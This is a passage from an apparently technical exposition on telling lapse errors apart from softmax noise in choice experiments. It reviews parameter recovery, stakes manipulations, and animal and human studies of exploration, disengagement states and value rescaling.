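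*Parameter recovery* checks whether an experiment could have measured ε and β well enough for the analyst's purpose. The analyst simulates an agent with known values of ε and β, making the same number of choices at the same stakes as in the experiment, and fits the model to the simulated choices. Over many repetitions, the fitted values should centre on the true ones, with a spread small enough for that purpose.

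For the worked data set, the large-sample formulas give the approximate spread of the estimates across data sets simulated from ε = 0.099 and β = 1.01. The standard deviation should be about 0.026 for the fitted lapse probability and 0.12 for the fitted inverse temperature, and the errors in the two estimates should have a correlation of about 0.56. When the fitted ε is too high by chance, the model attributes too many of the low-stakes errors to lapses and too few to softmax noise, so the fitted β tends to be too high as well.

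The analyst should repeat the exercise with other plausible values, including ε = 0. In data simulated from the pure softmax fit, with β = 0.58, about half of the fitted lapse probabilities should be 0 and about 5% should be above 0.03. A fitted ε of 0.02 from this design would therefore be weak evidence of lapsing.

A *posterior predictive check* simulates choices from the fitted model to see whether they reproduce the patterns in the data. The analyst should compare error rates at each stake separately, because a model can match the total number of errors and still distribute them wrongly. Here, the epsilon-greedy fit predicts the observed total of 112 errors but wrongly spreads them evenly, at 28 per stake.

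### Reward sensitivity and inverse temperature in mice

Parameter recovery checks only the parameters that the researcher varies. In the sucrose preference test, a mouse can drink from a bottle of water or a bottle of weak sugar solution, and researchers often interpret a reduced preference for sugar as a sign of anhedonia, a reduced ability to feel pleasure. Verharen, de Jong and colleagues (2023), in *A computational analysis of mouse behavior in the sucrose preference test*, had to hold β fixed because they couldn't separate it from how much the mice valued sugar.

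In Verharen and colleagues' model, the mouse learns what each bottle is worth and chooses between them by a softmax rule. Water has a value of 1 and sucrose a value of ρ, so once the mouse has learned both values fully (and ignoring any change in the value of a bottle it hasn't chosen for a while), it chooses sucrose with probability

P(sucrose) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(ρ − 1)))

The formula gives 73% for a mouse with ρ = 2 and β = 1, and also for one with ρ = 1.5 and β = 2, although the first cares more about sugar and the second chooses less noisily. Choices made during learning could in principle help distinguish the two mice, because their preferences would change slightly differently. But Verharen and colleagues could not separate a fall in ρ from a fall in β when they fitted the model, so they set β to 1 for every mouse.

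They then checked parameter recovery by simulating sessions of 250 choices with different values of ρ, the learning rate and a third parameter for how the value of an unchosen bottle changes. They simulated each combination 50 times and recovered the values. But they did not vary β, the inverse temperature, so the check shows that ρ can be measured if β is the same for all mice, but not whether a mouse with a low fitted ρ likes sugar less or chooses more randomly.

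This affects one of Verharen and colleagues' main findings, that male mice had a lower fitted ρ after four weeks of mild stress. They interpret this as anhedonia, but acknowledge that more random choice could produce the same pattern and suggest that it might count as a form of anhedonia too. The stressed males also took fewer licks per visit to the sucrose bottle relative to the water bottle, which makes a change in value more plausible because random choice between bottles would not obviously have that effect. However, licks per visit are only a rough guide to ρ, as they accounted for 26% of its variation across the 25 mice in the main experiment.

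Verharen and colleagues also compared softmax choice with epsilon-greedy choice, and the best of their 12 learning models used softmax. (Their ε is the reverse of a lapse probability, since 0 means random choice and 1 means always choosing the better bottle.) This is evidence that the mice's errors depended on value, but it does not show whether the mice also lapsed, because they did not fit a model with both kinds of error.

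### Perceptual noise and softmax noise in monkeys

Bouchacourt and colleagues could not separate a different pair of parameters. Their monkeys judged the colour or shape of an object that could be anywhere between two prototypes, such as red and green. In the model, the monkey sees a slightly wrong colour or shape and then picks the response most likely to earn a reward given what it saw. Even if it always picks that response, it makes more mistakes on ambiguous objects, because a small error of perception can put them in the wrong category.

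Softmax noise would produce much the same pattern, because an ambiguous object makes the expected rewards of two responses nearly equal. If both kinds of noise were free to vary, raising one and lowering the other would hardly change the fit, which is why Bouchacourt and colleagues fixed β at 10. At that value, an agent choosing between responses with a 60% and a 40% chance of reward still picks the worse one 12% of the time, so the estimate of perceptual noise depends somewhat on the chosen β.

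Bouchacourt and colleagues avoided a similar problem with lapses by measuring them from errors that perceptual noise does not produce. A monkey that mistakes red for green moves its eyes to the wrong end of the correct response axis. Late in a block of trials, when the monkey has worked out which axis to use, an eye movement along the other axis can't be due to a misjudged colour or shape. Their lapse estimate, which they based on these movements, therefore did not depend on how they modelled perception.

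## Checking whether the lapse rate stays constant as rewards change

An error floor measured with very clear stimuli may include softmax errors as well as lapses, because an observer who is certain of the answer still compares finite rewards. The experimenter has to change the reward to tell the two apart.

### An error floor created by a limited reward

Suppose a correct response earns reward r and a wrong one earns nothing. If the agent thinks the right-hand response is correct with probability ρ, it expects ρr from going right and (1 − ρ)r from going left, so the payoff difference is (2ρ − 1)r. Clearer evidence moves ρ towards 1, but the payoff difference can't exceed r, so the softmax error rate can't fall below 1/(1 + exp(βr)).

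If βr = 2.2, an agent that is 75% sure of the answer goes against its own judgement in 25% of trials, and an agent that is certain still does so in 10%. The psychometric function levels off at 90% correct, so fitting it gives a lapse rate (λ) of 0.10 even though the agent never lapses.

If softmax noise causes the entire 10% error floor, multiplying the reward by 1.5 raises the odds of a correct choice from 9 to 27 (9^1.5 = 27) and lowers the floor to 3.6%, while dividing the reward by 1.5 raises the floor to 18.8%. A floor due to lapses would stay at 10% in both cases. If lapses accounted for half of the original floor (ε = 0.10), the floor would be 6.3% with the larger reward and 16.8% with the smaller one.

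Testing both a larger and a smaller reward is much more informative than testing only one. With 200 easy trials at each reward and no lapses, the drop from 10% to 3.6% is 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.5, while the gap between the smaller and larger rewards is 15.2 points, with a standard error of 3.1.

### Lapses in rats that judged clicks and flashes

Pisupati and colleagues tested whether rewards affect the error floor in rats. A rat held its snout in a central port while clicks, flashes or both arrived for one second, at 9 to 16 events per second. The rat could then earn a 24-microlitre drop of water at the right-hand port if the rate was above 12.5, or at the left-hand port if it was lower.

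Seventeen rats completed 347,537 trials. The fitted lapse probability, ε, averaged 0.06 when clicks and flashes came together, 0.17 for flashes alone and 0.21 for clicks alone. If rats guess without bias when they lapse, these values correspond to minimum error rates of 3%, 8.5% and 10.5%. A model with a separate lapse probability for each kind of stimulus fitted better than a model with a single lapse probability for all three. This held for all 17 rats by the Akaike criterion, and for 13 by a criterion that penalises extra parameters more heavily.

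When the researchers assumed a single lapse probability for all stimuli, the rats seemed to combine sight and hearing better than an ideal observer could, which is impossible. The discrepancy disappeared when the researchers let the lapse probability vary.

Pisupati and colleagues compared three explanations for the lapses. In the *fixed-error* account, the rat sometimes makes a movement error, or it explores at random on a fixed share of trials. Lapses should then be equally common for every kind of stimulus, but they were not.

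In the *inattention* account, the rat sometimes misses the stimulus and guesses. This could explain the differences if a rat is less likely to miss clicks and flashes together than either alone. To test this, the researchers gave five rats "neutral" trials, in which the click rate varied as usual but the flashes always came at 12 per second, too close to the boundary to help much. These trials were as noticeable as ordinary trials with both clicks and flashes, and the rats couldn't tell the two kinds of trial apart without attending to the stimulus. Inattention should therefore have been equally common in both, but the rats lapsed more on neutral trials.

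In the third account, *exploration*, the rat knows which category the stimulus belongs to but isn't sure what each response will earn, so it occasionally tries the one it rates lower. Pisupati and colleagues model this with *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent draws a plausible value for each action from its current beliefs and takes the action with the higher draw. When the agent is unsure of the values, the distributions it draws from overlap more, so it picks the lower-rated action more often. This approximates a softmax rule with a β that falls as uncertainty about value rises.

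Hard-to-judge stimuli add to that uncertainty. A rat that earns water for going right after an ambiguous series of clicks can't tell whether the click rate was high or low, so it learns less about how much reward each response brings. The exploration account therefore predicts more lapses on clicks-only and neutral trials.

The limited reward alone can't explain these differences, because the water reward was the same for every kind of stimulus. Floors of 10.5% for clicks and 3% for the combined stimuli would require β to be about 1.6 times as high for the combined stimuli. The exploration account therefore depends on both a limited reward and a β that changes with uncertainty.

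### Changing the reward on one side

The accounts also predict different results when only the right-hand reward changes. Under exploration, the floor on each side is 1/(1 + exp(βr)), where r is the reward for the correct response on that side. Changing the right-hand reward should therefore affect errors only on trials where right is correct.

If lapses come from inattention, changing the reward on one side should move the error floors on both sides. A rat that lapses on 20% of trials and guesses evenly has a floor of 10% on each side. If a larger reward on the right leads it to guess right 70% of the time, its floor falls to 6% on right trials and rises to 14% on left trials. Fixed errors don't depend on rewards, so neither floor should move.

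The next table lists these predictions. "Right trials" are those on which right is the correct response. The last column is for a different experiment, in which rats that wrongly went left on a right trial received water half the time.

| | Larger reward on the right | Smaller reward on the right | Half of wrong left choices rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed errors | no change | no change | no change |
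| Inattention | fewer errors on right trials, more on left trials | more errors on right trials, fewer on left trials | more errors on right trials, fewer on left trials |
| Exploration | fewer errors on right trials only | more errors on right trials only | more errors on right trials only |
| Observed | fewer errors on right trials only | more errors on right trials only | more errors on right trials only |

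Pisupati and colleagues increased the right-hand reward from 24 to 36 microlitres for three rats. Over 6,976 trials, these rats made fewer errors at the highest event rates and about as many as before at the lowest. The researchers cut the right-hand reward to 16 microlitres for three other rats, which completed 11,164 trials. These rats made more errors at the highest rates and, again, about as many as before at the lowest.

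The experiment with rewarded errors included five rats and 34,292 trials. Rewarding half of the wrong left choices halves the payoff difference between the two choices on right trials, from r to r/2, and leaves it unchanged on left trials. Under softmax choice with a fixed β, this would raise a 10% error floor on right trials to 25%. Errors did rise, and only on right trials.

The rats also did "sure-bet" trials (6% of the total in the reward-size experiment), in which a light showed which port had the water. The rats chose wrongly on between 0.3% and 1.1% of these trials, and changing the reward made no noticeable difference. Slips of movement should be about as common on these trials as on the others, so they can't explain a floor near 10%.

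Sure-bet trials are also strong evidence against softmax choice with a constant β. If a correct choice earned the same amount of water as on an ordinary trial, the formula predicts the same minimum error rate for both. An error rate near 1% would require β to be at least twice as high as for clicks alone. Pisupati and colleagues attribute the difference to certainty about value, since a rat has nothing to learn from visiting the unlit port. These trials are weaker evidence against inattention, because a lit port may attract the attention of a rat that would have ignored a series of clicks.

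### Objections from the paper's reviewers

The reward-size experiment used only three rats in each group. Thousands of trials per group make the estimates for those rats precise, but they don't show how much other rats would vary. The journal's reviewers also pointed out that the two groups already differed when the rewards were equal, by about as much as their performance changed when the rewards did. Pisupati and colleagues replied that they had compared each rat only with itself, before and after the change.

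That answers the objection about the groups, but every rat had the equal rewards first, so practice could have affected the comparison. Rats tend to lapse less as they gain experience, which could account for some of the improvement in the group with the larger reward but can't explain why errors rose in the other group. Practice is unlikely to be the main cause, because the two groups changed in opposite directions, and only on the side where the reward had changed.

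The evidence from the neutral trials is weaker when each rat is considered separately. The reviewers noted that the inattention model seemed to fit one of the five rats better than the exploration model did, and another about equally well. Pisupati and colleagues replied that these two rats lapsed so rarely that a model with no lapses fitted them best. The exploration model fitted the other three better, so only those three provide individual evidence against inattention in that experiment.

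The reviewers also asked why well-trained rats kept exploring when the rules never changed. Pisupati and colleagues agreed that the best strategy would be to stop exploring once the values were certain. They suggested that the rats behaved as if rewards might change, which would make occasional checks worthwhile. When they reversed the rule for a few rats, the rats unlearned the old one faster than an agent that assumed fixed rewards would have. The researchers described this result as preliminary and left it out of the paper.

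The most serious alternative to exploration was that rewards might affect how closely the rats paid attention. A larger reward on one side would then make lapses rarer and also draw the remaining guesses to that side. These two effects can cancel out on left trials. For example, suppose a larger reward on the right reduces ε from 0.20 to 0.136, and 74% of the rat's guesses now go to the right. Its error floor falls from 10% to 3.6% on right trials and stays at 10% on left trials, exactly as under exploration.

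Pisupati and colleagues accepted that this account could explain the reward-size results, although the two effects would have to be finely balanced. They argued that it fails in the experiment with rewarded errors, where the rats earned water more often overall. The rats should therefore have paid more attention and lapsed less, but their total lapse rate rose.

Fixed errors and simple inattention are therefore not enough to explain these rats' lapses in the reward experiments. The results fit exploration better than reward-driven attention, though that comparison rests on five animals. An agent has less reason to explore when it can see the payoffs, but a stakes experiment with visible payoffs should still test whether ε is the same at every stake.

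### Lapses that come in spells

The combined rule assumes that the agent is equally likely to lapse on every choice, whether or not it lapsed on the previous one. In *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022) found that mice instead lapsed mainly during periods when they paid little attention to the stimulus.

Thirty-seven mice turned a wheel to show whether a striped pattern had appeared on the left or right of a screen. The *hidden Markov model* used to analyse their choices assumes that an animal is in one of a few unobserved states, and that its chance of moving to another state depends on its current one. Each state has a logistic choice rule with its own weights for the stimulus, a constant bias towards one side, the previous choice and the side of the previous stimulus. The usual lapse model is a special case with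 an attentive state and a guessing state, in which the next state doesn't depend on the current one.

A model with three states predicted new choices better than the usual lapse model for every mouse. Most mice had an "engaged" state, in which choices followed the stimulus closely, and two states with a strong bias to the left or right. One mouse was correct in 90% of trials when engaged and in about 60% when biased. In the median mouse, an engaged spell lasted about 24 trials and a biased one 12 or 13. If lapses were independent and occurred on 20% of trials, a run of lapses would last only 1.25 trials on average.

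The mice changed state at least once in 83% of the 2,017 sessions, counting only the first 90 trials of each, so the states did not merely reflect good and bad days. The three-state model also did better than one in which the animal's strategy drifted gradually. Although the model used only choices, response times differed between engaged and biased trials in all 37 mice, with the slowest responses in the biased states.

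A three-state agent of this kind can have the same psychometric function as an agent with independent lapses. The two would also have the same error curve in a stakes experiment if spells began and ended regardless of the stake and choices during a spell ignored the payoffs. The estimate of ε would then be correct on average, but its standard error could be far too small.

Suppose an agent disengages in spells that average 12 trials and make up 10% of all trials, and chooses at random during them. Its error floor is 5%. With 200 consecutive trials at a very high stake, the standard error of the estimated floor is 4.8 percentage points, compared with 1.5 if lapses were independent. Scattering the 200 trials at random among 600 others reduces the standard error to 2.8 points. Resampling whole blocks of trials instead of single trials would give a more realistic confidence interval.

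To check for spells, the analyst can compare high-stakes trials that follow a high-stakes error with those that follow a correct choice. In the example, when both trials are at the top stake, the agent errs 46% of the time after an error and 2.9% after a correct choice. If lapses were independent, it would err 5% of the time in both cases. Low-stakes errors are less useful because many come from softmax noise.

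*Sensory processing in humans and mice fluctuates between external and internal modes* (2023) uses a similar test. In individual mice, choices that matched the stimulus clustered more than they did in randomly shuffled data, over spans of about 4.6 trials. The paper notes a complication in the task design: after a mouse made an error on an easy stimulus, the program showed another easy one in the same place, which made a correct choice especially likely. An experimenter who wants to test for spells should choose each trial without regard to the previous response.

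Spells of disengagement matter more when disengaged choices still depend weakly on payoffs. The agent then has a high β for part of the session and a low β for the rest, and a model with a single β may treat the extra errors as lapses, even though higher stakes would eventually remove them. *Diurnal rhythms of choice* (2026) reports states of this kind in two representative rats. The states differed mainly in how strongly choices followed the stimulus.

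Researchers can also look for signs of disengagement other than the choices themselves. *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* (2024) reports that mice switched between several performance states, and that these states were predicted by the mice's movements unrelated to the task and by their arousal. If such measures also predict errors at the highest stake, the lapse rate probably isn't constant.

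Rewards may affect when an agent switches between engaged and disengaged states. *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* (2025) describes two engaged and two disengaged states in mice, and uses past choices, stimulus positions and rewards to help predict when the animals switch between them. A large reward on one trial could therefore keep an agent engaged on the next, even if the next stake is low. The analyst can test for this by adding the previous stake and outcome to the model of the lapse rate, ε.

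In Ashwood and colleagues' human data, a model with two or three persistent states fitted 24 of 27 people better than the usual lapse model, but the improvement was much smaller than for the example mouse. People's two states differed mainly in which answer they favoured, and they responded to the stimulus in both. The results for mice therefore don't show that people stop paying attention for a dozen trials at a time.

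### Attention that depends on what it earns

An agent may also attend more closely when more is at stake. Economists call this *rational inattention*. Processing information takes effort, so an agent does best to put in more effort where it brings more reward.

Grujic, Brus and colleagues (2022), in *Rational inattention in mice*, trained seven mice to choose the more vertical of two striped patterns for a milkshake reward. In the first condition, every correct choice earned the same amount. In the second, correct choices earned more if the chosen pattern was closer to vertical, and in the third, they earned more if it was closer to horizontal. The rule and the mix of patterns stayed the same throughout, so even in the third condition a mouse earned nothing unless it chose the more vertical pattern.

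The mice distinguished near-vertical patterns relatively well when those earned larger rewards, and the advantage shifted towards horizontal ones when the rewards were reversed. In the researchers' model, an agent with limited precision would lose about 10 to 20% of its reward if it divided that precision wrongly for the condition. A model with the best division for each condition fitted the mice's behaviour better than one with precision spread evenly.

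This is evidence that rewards affect how precisely mice perceive a stimulus, but not that they affect lapses. The best of the simpler models had a lapse rate of 0.091, and adding separate lapse rates did not clearly improve the fit. Grujic and colleagues also changed which patterns earned large rewards, whereas a stakes experiment multiplies every reward. If raising the stakes only increases precision, β rises with k and ε stays constant.

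An agent could instead decide on each trial whether to pay attention at all. Then ε would fall as the stake rises, and a low floor at high stakes would say little about lapses at the baseline stake. Suppose β is 1 per point, ΔV is 1 point, and the lapse probability halves each time the stake doubles:

| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True ε | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
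| Error rate | 31.5% | 15.7% | 4.2% | 1.3% |

The error rate at k = 8 gives the correct lapse rate for that stake, about 2.5% of trials, but the agent lapses eight times as often at the baseline stake. Applying the two-stake formula to neighbouring stakes gives ε = −0.32, 0.03 and 0.02. The negative value, which comes from the two lowest stakes, is a sign that the model is wrong, but with a few hundred trials that estimate is too noisy to be a reliable warning.

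Adding a plainly worse third option gives a better check. If the options are worth 10, 9 and 2 points, all multiplied by k, the agent in the table would choose the worst one on 6.7% of trials at k = 1 and 0.8% at k = 8. If ε were constant, this percentage would stay the same. With 200 trials at each of these two stakes, the expected drop is about three times its standard error.

This check measures ε at each stake without relying on how fast softmax errors fall. The added-constant control is still useful because it can show whether larger payments alone make the agent more attentive. If ε changes, the experimenter should report it separately for each stake instead of as a single lapse probability.

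### Errors that gather information

An agent may choose a worse option to learn something, even after it knows the payoffs. In *The hidden (informational) value of lapses*, Ramirez-Ruiz, Zid and colleagues (2025) studied two macaques that saw options one after another and had to decide when to stop. Once it knew the best option, an agent that only wanted reward would have waited for it. The monkeys sometimes chose other options and gave up reward, even when the outcome of every choice was certain.

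The researchers explain this with a model that trades off the rate of reward against the rate at which the animal gains information. They conclude that monkeys value information even when it is useless to them. The evidence is preliminary because it comes from a conference abstract about two animals. If the results hold up, making the payoffs certain and visible would not be enough to rule out exploratory errors.

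To find out whether errors seek information, an experimenter can vary how much the agent knows about each option. *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism* (2025) uses a task in which people see some payouts from two options before they choose freely. In one condition they see two payouts from each option. In the other they see one payout from one option and three from the other, so choosing the first would teach them more. In the notation used here, the choice rule is

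P(left) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(ΔR + A·ΔI + b)))

ΔR is the difference between the average payouts seen on the left and right, and b is a preference for the left side. ΔI is 1 if the left option is more informative, −1 if the right one is, and 0 if they are equally informative. A is the *information bonus*, the amount of reward the person would give up for the more informative option. A person with a positive A makes more errors when the worse option is the less familiar one, whereas lapses would not depend on ΔI.

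Older adults chose the more informative option less often than younger adults, whatever the difference in reward. Their choices between equally informative options were also less noisy, but only when they had several choices left. A single lapse probability would have hidden these two separate differences.

Another check is to vary the number of choices still to come, because information is worth more if the agent can use it later. *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* (2026) reports that people sought information more when they had more choices ahead. When they had seen two payouts from each option, having more choices ahead also made them pick the one with the lower average payout more often. Neither option was more informative in that condition, so the extra errors can't have come from a preference for the less familiar one. A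 constant lapse rate can't explain them either, because the error rate depended on whether information could be used later, as it did in the apple-picking studies.

Exploration can therefore respond to the agent's circumstances even when it selects options at random. *Pupil size predicts exploration through critical slowing in prefrontal dynamics* (2025) notes that humans and other primates often explore at random even when better strategies are available. So although errors that favour the less familiar option are good evidence of information seeking, errors spread evenly between options don't rule out exploration.

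Raising the stakes may not remove exploratory errors. If information is worth a fixed number of points to the agent, a large enough payoff difference will outweigh it. But if the information concerns future payoffs that the experimenter has also multiplied by k, its value may rise with them, so an option worth trying at the baseline stake may still be worth trying at k = 8. The experimenter can test this by telling the agent that the current choice is the last one at these payoffs. Errors made to improve later choices should then disappear, while lapses should continue at the same rate. An agent that is curious about information with no practical use could still explore on the last choice.

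## Other causes of a constant error rate at high stakes

If lapses become rarer as rewards grow, a stakes experiment can miss them. It can also suggest lapses where there are none, because an agent that never lapses may keep making errors at very high stakes. The next table compares the mixed agent (ε = 0.10, β = 1) with four agents that never lapse. All five err in 29.2% of choices at the baseline stake.

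| Agent | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 16 | k = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 29.2% | 15.7% | 6.6% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Value levels off | 29.2% | 18.1% | 9.4% | 5.6% | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| Values fully rescaled | 29.2% | 29.2% | 29.2% | 29.2% | 29.2% | 29.2% |
| Heavy-tailed noise | 29.2% | 18.4% | 10.0% | 5.2% | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| β varies between trials | 29.2% | 20.0% | 12.2% | 6.8% | 3.6% | 1.9% |

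At k = 8, three of the four are within two percentage points of the mixed agent. The fully rescaled agent looks like an epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.584.

### Value that levels off

An agent may care less and less about each extra point. Suppose one button gives k points and the other gives nothing, and the agent's valuation of the difference, on the same scale as βkΔV, approaches 3 as k grows but never exceeds it. The agent's error rate then can't fall below 1/(1 + exp(3)), or 4.7%, which an analyst would mistake for a lapse probability of about 0.095. The minimum error rate depends strongly on the limit, and is 11.9% for a limit of 2 but only 0.7% for a limit of 5.

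If both buttons give points, a ceiling on value eventually makes errors more common again as the stakes rise, because the values of 3k and 2k points both approach the ceiling and the difference between them shrinks. An error rate that rises at the highest stakes is therefore a warning sign of such a ceiling.

Disagreement between estimates from the two-stake formula is another warning. For the agent in the table, stakes 1 and 2 give ε = 0.25, stakes 2 and 4 give 0.16, and stakes 4 and 8 give 0.11. But the estimates settle near 0.095 as the stakes rise, so the disagreement disappears at high stakes, where an experimenter trusts the data most.

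A better check is to keep the top prize and change the chance of winning it. At k = 16, the levelling agent errs in 4.8% of choices between a certain 16 points and nothing. If the button instead offers a 50% chance of 16 points, the value difference halves and the error rate rises to 18.3%. The mixed agent still errs in 5.0% of these choices, because an expected gain of 8 points is enough to remove its softmax errors. Halving the prize would be much less informative, since the levelling agent values 8 points almost as highly as 16. The check assumes that the agent roughly weights a prize by its probability.

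### Values rescaled to the range on offer

People may also judge a payoff by its position among the payoffs available. *Range normalisation* is a simple version of this idea:

rescaled value = (payoff − lowest payoff)/(highest payoff − lowest payoff)

If the range covers only the two buttons' payoffs, the better button always has a rescaled value of 1 and the worse one 0. Multiplying both payoffs by k doesn't change these values, so a softmax agent that uses them has the same error rate at every stake.

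Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018), in *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, tested for rescaling in 60 people. Participants learned by trial and error which of two symbols was better. Some pairs had €1 at stake and others had 10 cents. The better symbol won the money, or avoided losing it, 75% of the time, and the worse one did so 25% of the time. The tenfold increase in stakes raised the share of correct choices by only 10 percentage points in one experiment and 5 in the other.

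Participants then chose between symbols from different pairs. They took the better symbol from the 10-cent winning pair, worth 7.5 cents on average, in 71% of the choices that included it. They took the worse symbol from the €1 winning pair, worth 25 cents on average, in only 41%. Lapses can't explain this reversal, because random choice would only have pulled the two percentages together.

The rescaling was partial, as the best-fitting model averaged the actual and rescaled rewards with about equal weight. A win of €1 then counts as 1 and a win of 10 cents as 0.55, so a tenfold increase in payoff produces only a 1.8-fold increase in value. A model in which people cared less about each extra cent fit accuracy during learning equally well. Only the choices between symbols from different pairs favoured rescaling, which suggests that error rates at several stakes can't distinguish rescaling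 from caring less about each extra cent.

Partial rescaling slows the fall in errors without stopping it. For example, suppose a softmax agent with β = 0.886 gives half the weight to kΔV and half to a rescaled difference fixed at 1. It errs in 29.2%, 20.9%, 9.8% and 1.8% of choices at stakes 1, 2, 4 and 8. The two-stake formula gives ε = 0.37 from the first two stakes, but the error rate at k = 8 means ε can't be above 0.04.

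Anlló, Bavard and colleagues (2023), in *Outcome context-dependence is not WEIRD*, repeated this kind of experiment with 561 people in 11 countries. The better symbol was worth 5 points more than the worse one in some pairs and 0.5 points more in others, but accuracy was about 80% in both. That result alone would fit epsilon-greedy choice, though it includes early errors by people who had not yet learned the values. In later choices between a symbol worth 2.5 points on average and one worth 0.75, people chose the better one only 33% of the time, which is below chance and so not explained by random lapses alone.

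When Anlló and colleagues described the same two options as lotteries, with prizes and probabilities on screen, people chose the better one about 60% of the time. Visible payoffs therefore seem to prevent the strongest effects of rescaling. But the researchers did not multiply all the payoffs in this version, so a stakes experiment with visible payoffs still needs a check for rescaling.

*Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* proposes a different mechanism, in which people add to the payoff an all-or-nothing internal reward for having picked the best available option. On this account, part of the value difference stays fixed while the rest grows with the stake, so errors should still vanish if the stakes are high enough.

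### Checking for rescaling within one stake level

The test fails when an agent rescales the payoffs at each stake level by that level's own range. If the agent instead rescales by the range of the whole session, it divides every payoff difference by the same number, which only changes the unit of β.

People are more likely to rescale values when each stake runs in a separate block. In *Adaptive coding occurs in object categorization*, people judged images that blended faces with houses, and they adapted to the range of images within blocks of about 80 trials. Mixing the stakes helps but may not be enough. Bavard and colleagues mixed their €1 and 10-cent pairs, and people still rescaled, probably because each pair had its own symbols. So a stakes experiment should use the same buttons or symbols at every stake.

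The experimenter can check for rescaling by changing the ratio of the payoffs within one stake level. Suppose the largest payoff at k = 8 is 24 points, and the agent divides every payoff by 24 before applying the softmax rule. If this agent errs in 29.2% of choices between 24 and 16, it will err in 44.5% of choices between 24 and 22, and in 9.8% of choices between 24 and 4. An epsilon-greedy agent with the same error rate for 24 and 16 will also err in 29.2% of choices between the other two pairs.

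This check fails if the agent sets the range using only the two payoffs on offer, because every pair is then rescaled to 1 and 0. Adding a third option that pays nothing solves the problem. The range then runs from 0 to 24, and the middle option's rescaled value is 0.67 when it pays 16 and 0.17 when it pays 4.

### Contextual utility

Economists have a similar model for choices between lotteries. In Wilcox (2011), *Stochastically More Risk Averse*, the noise depends on the range of prizes in the pair. This model, called *contextual utility*, gives the probability of choosing lottery S over lottery R as

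P(S) = F(λ·(V(S) − V(R))/(u(highest prize) − u(lowest prize)))

F is an S-shaped curve such as the logistic, V is the value of a lottery, u is the utility of a prize, and λ sets how strongly choice follows value. If utility is a power of the payoff, multiplying all the prizes by k multiplies the numerator and denominator of the fraction by the same factor. The choice probability therefore stays the same at every stake, even without lapses.

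The *strict utility* rule, which compares the logarithms of the two values, also keeps the error rate constant as stakes rise if utility is a power function. Holt and Laury used this rule to analyse lottery choices at several stakes, and concluded that people became relatively more risk averse as payoffs rose. Wilcox points out in *Predicting Risky Choices Out-of-Context* that this conclusion may depend on the rule. The same broad pattern fits constant relative risk aversion if noise stays fixed while payoffs grow, because people then follow their existing preference for safety more consistently.

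Wilcox's 2011 paper reports that contextual utility explained and predicted choices in one data set at least as well as other models. In *Judging statistical models of individual decision making under risk* (2012), Drichoutis and Lusk came closer to a stakes experiment. They gave 100 students in Greece ten lottery choices and the same ten with every payoff multiplied by five, randomising which set came first. Adding the contextual correction improved the fit of every model they compared.

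All ten choices at a given stake used the same prizes, so the correction was the same for all of them and could improve the fit only by changing how the two stakes compared. The result suggests that choices were less consistent at high stakes than a model with fixed noise predicts. But the models gave everyone the same attitude to risk, so differences in attitude between people count as noise, and these differences need not shrink as payoffs grow. The finding is therefore weaker evidence about the noise in any one person's choices.

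### A test of the Fechner model

The Basic Fechner model assumes that the noise in a lottery's value doesn't depend on the alternative. *Testing the 'standard' model of stochastic choice under risk* (Butler, Isoni and Loomes, 2012) tested this assumption with 138 students. Each student saw a long-shot bet with a 25% chance of £40 and a safer bet with either a 90% or a 65% chance of £10. The researchers paired each bet with a series of sure amounts from £4 to £10, and with a series of 10% to 25% chances of £60. The students made each choice three times.

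People choose a bet less often as the alternative improves, and this decline is more gradual if the bet's value is noisier. Under the Basic Fechner model, the same bet should therefore look noisier in both series. Instead, the long-shot bet looked noisier when the alternatives were sure amounts of money, and the safer bet looked noisier when they were chances of winning £60. Over 70% of individual students showed this reversal, and about 14% showed the opposite one.

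Contextual utility can explain only half of this pattern. When people choose between a bet and a certain amount, the range of prizes is £40 for the long-shot bet and £10 for the safer one, so the model predicts more noise for the long shot. When they choose between a bet and a chance of £60, the range is £60 for both bets, so the model predicts no difference.

The experiment shows that noise can depend on the pair of options, so an analyst can't assume it stays fixed when payoffs change. Butler and colleagues did not multiply the payoffs, so their results don't show how noise changes when all payoffs rise together.

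A random-preference model reproduced both halves of the pattern. In one example, a person draws one of twenty utility functions for each choice, and each function raises the payoff to a power between 0.1 and 1.5. Offered £15 for certain or a 25% chance of £40, this person would take the gamble under two of the twenty functions, or 10% of the time. Multiplying both payoffs by eight doesn't change the ranking under any of the functions, so the rate stays at 10%. An analyst who counts the gamble as an error would infer ε = 0.20.

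Guaranteed payoffs provide a simple way to tell lapses from varying tastes, because lapses still cause errors in a choice between £15 and £10, while varying tastes do not. This is one reason to use buttons with fixed, visible payoffs instead of lotteries.

### A fivefold reward in a bandit task

In a *bandit task*, people learn how often each option wins by trying it. Shimomura and Morita (2024) used one in *The Effect of Reward Magnitude on Different Types of Exploration* to test whether people choose less randomly when rewards are larger. They analysed data from 198 people who each played 30 blocks of 20 trials. The options were pictures with win probabilities between 20% and 80%. A win earned a coin, which the participant spent on a bonus machine that paid about 100 points in half of the blocks and about 20 in the other half. Participants knew both amounts.

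The fitted inverse temperature was higher in the high-reward blocks, averaging about 5.7 compared with 5.0. Shimomura and Morita conclude that larger rewards reduce random exploration. Someone running an experiment that varies the stakes might read this as evidence that people concentrate harder when more is at stake.

The units of value suggest a different reading, because the model coded value as the probability of winning, from 0 to 1, and left out the size of the prize. If people valued points in proportion to their number and their noise stayed the same, β on this scale should have risen fivefold, from 5 to about 25, but it rose by only an eighth. Measured per point, β fell from 0.25 to 0.057. The fitting procedure limited β to 20, so a full fivefold increase could not have appeared, but the estimates were far below that limit.

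Suppose a person believes that one option wins 65% of the time and another wins 50% of the time. Without the model's adjustments for novelty and uncertainty, the fitted values imply errors in 32% of low-reward choices and 30% of high-reward choices. Ordinary scaling would have reduced the high-reward error rate to about 2%.

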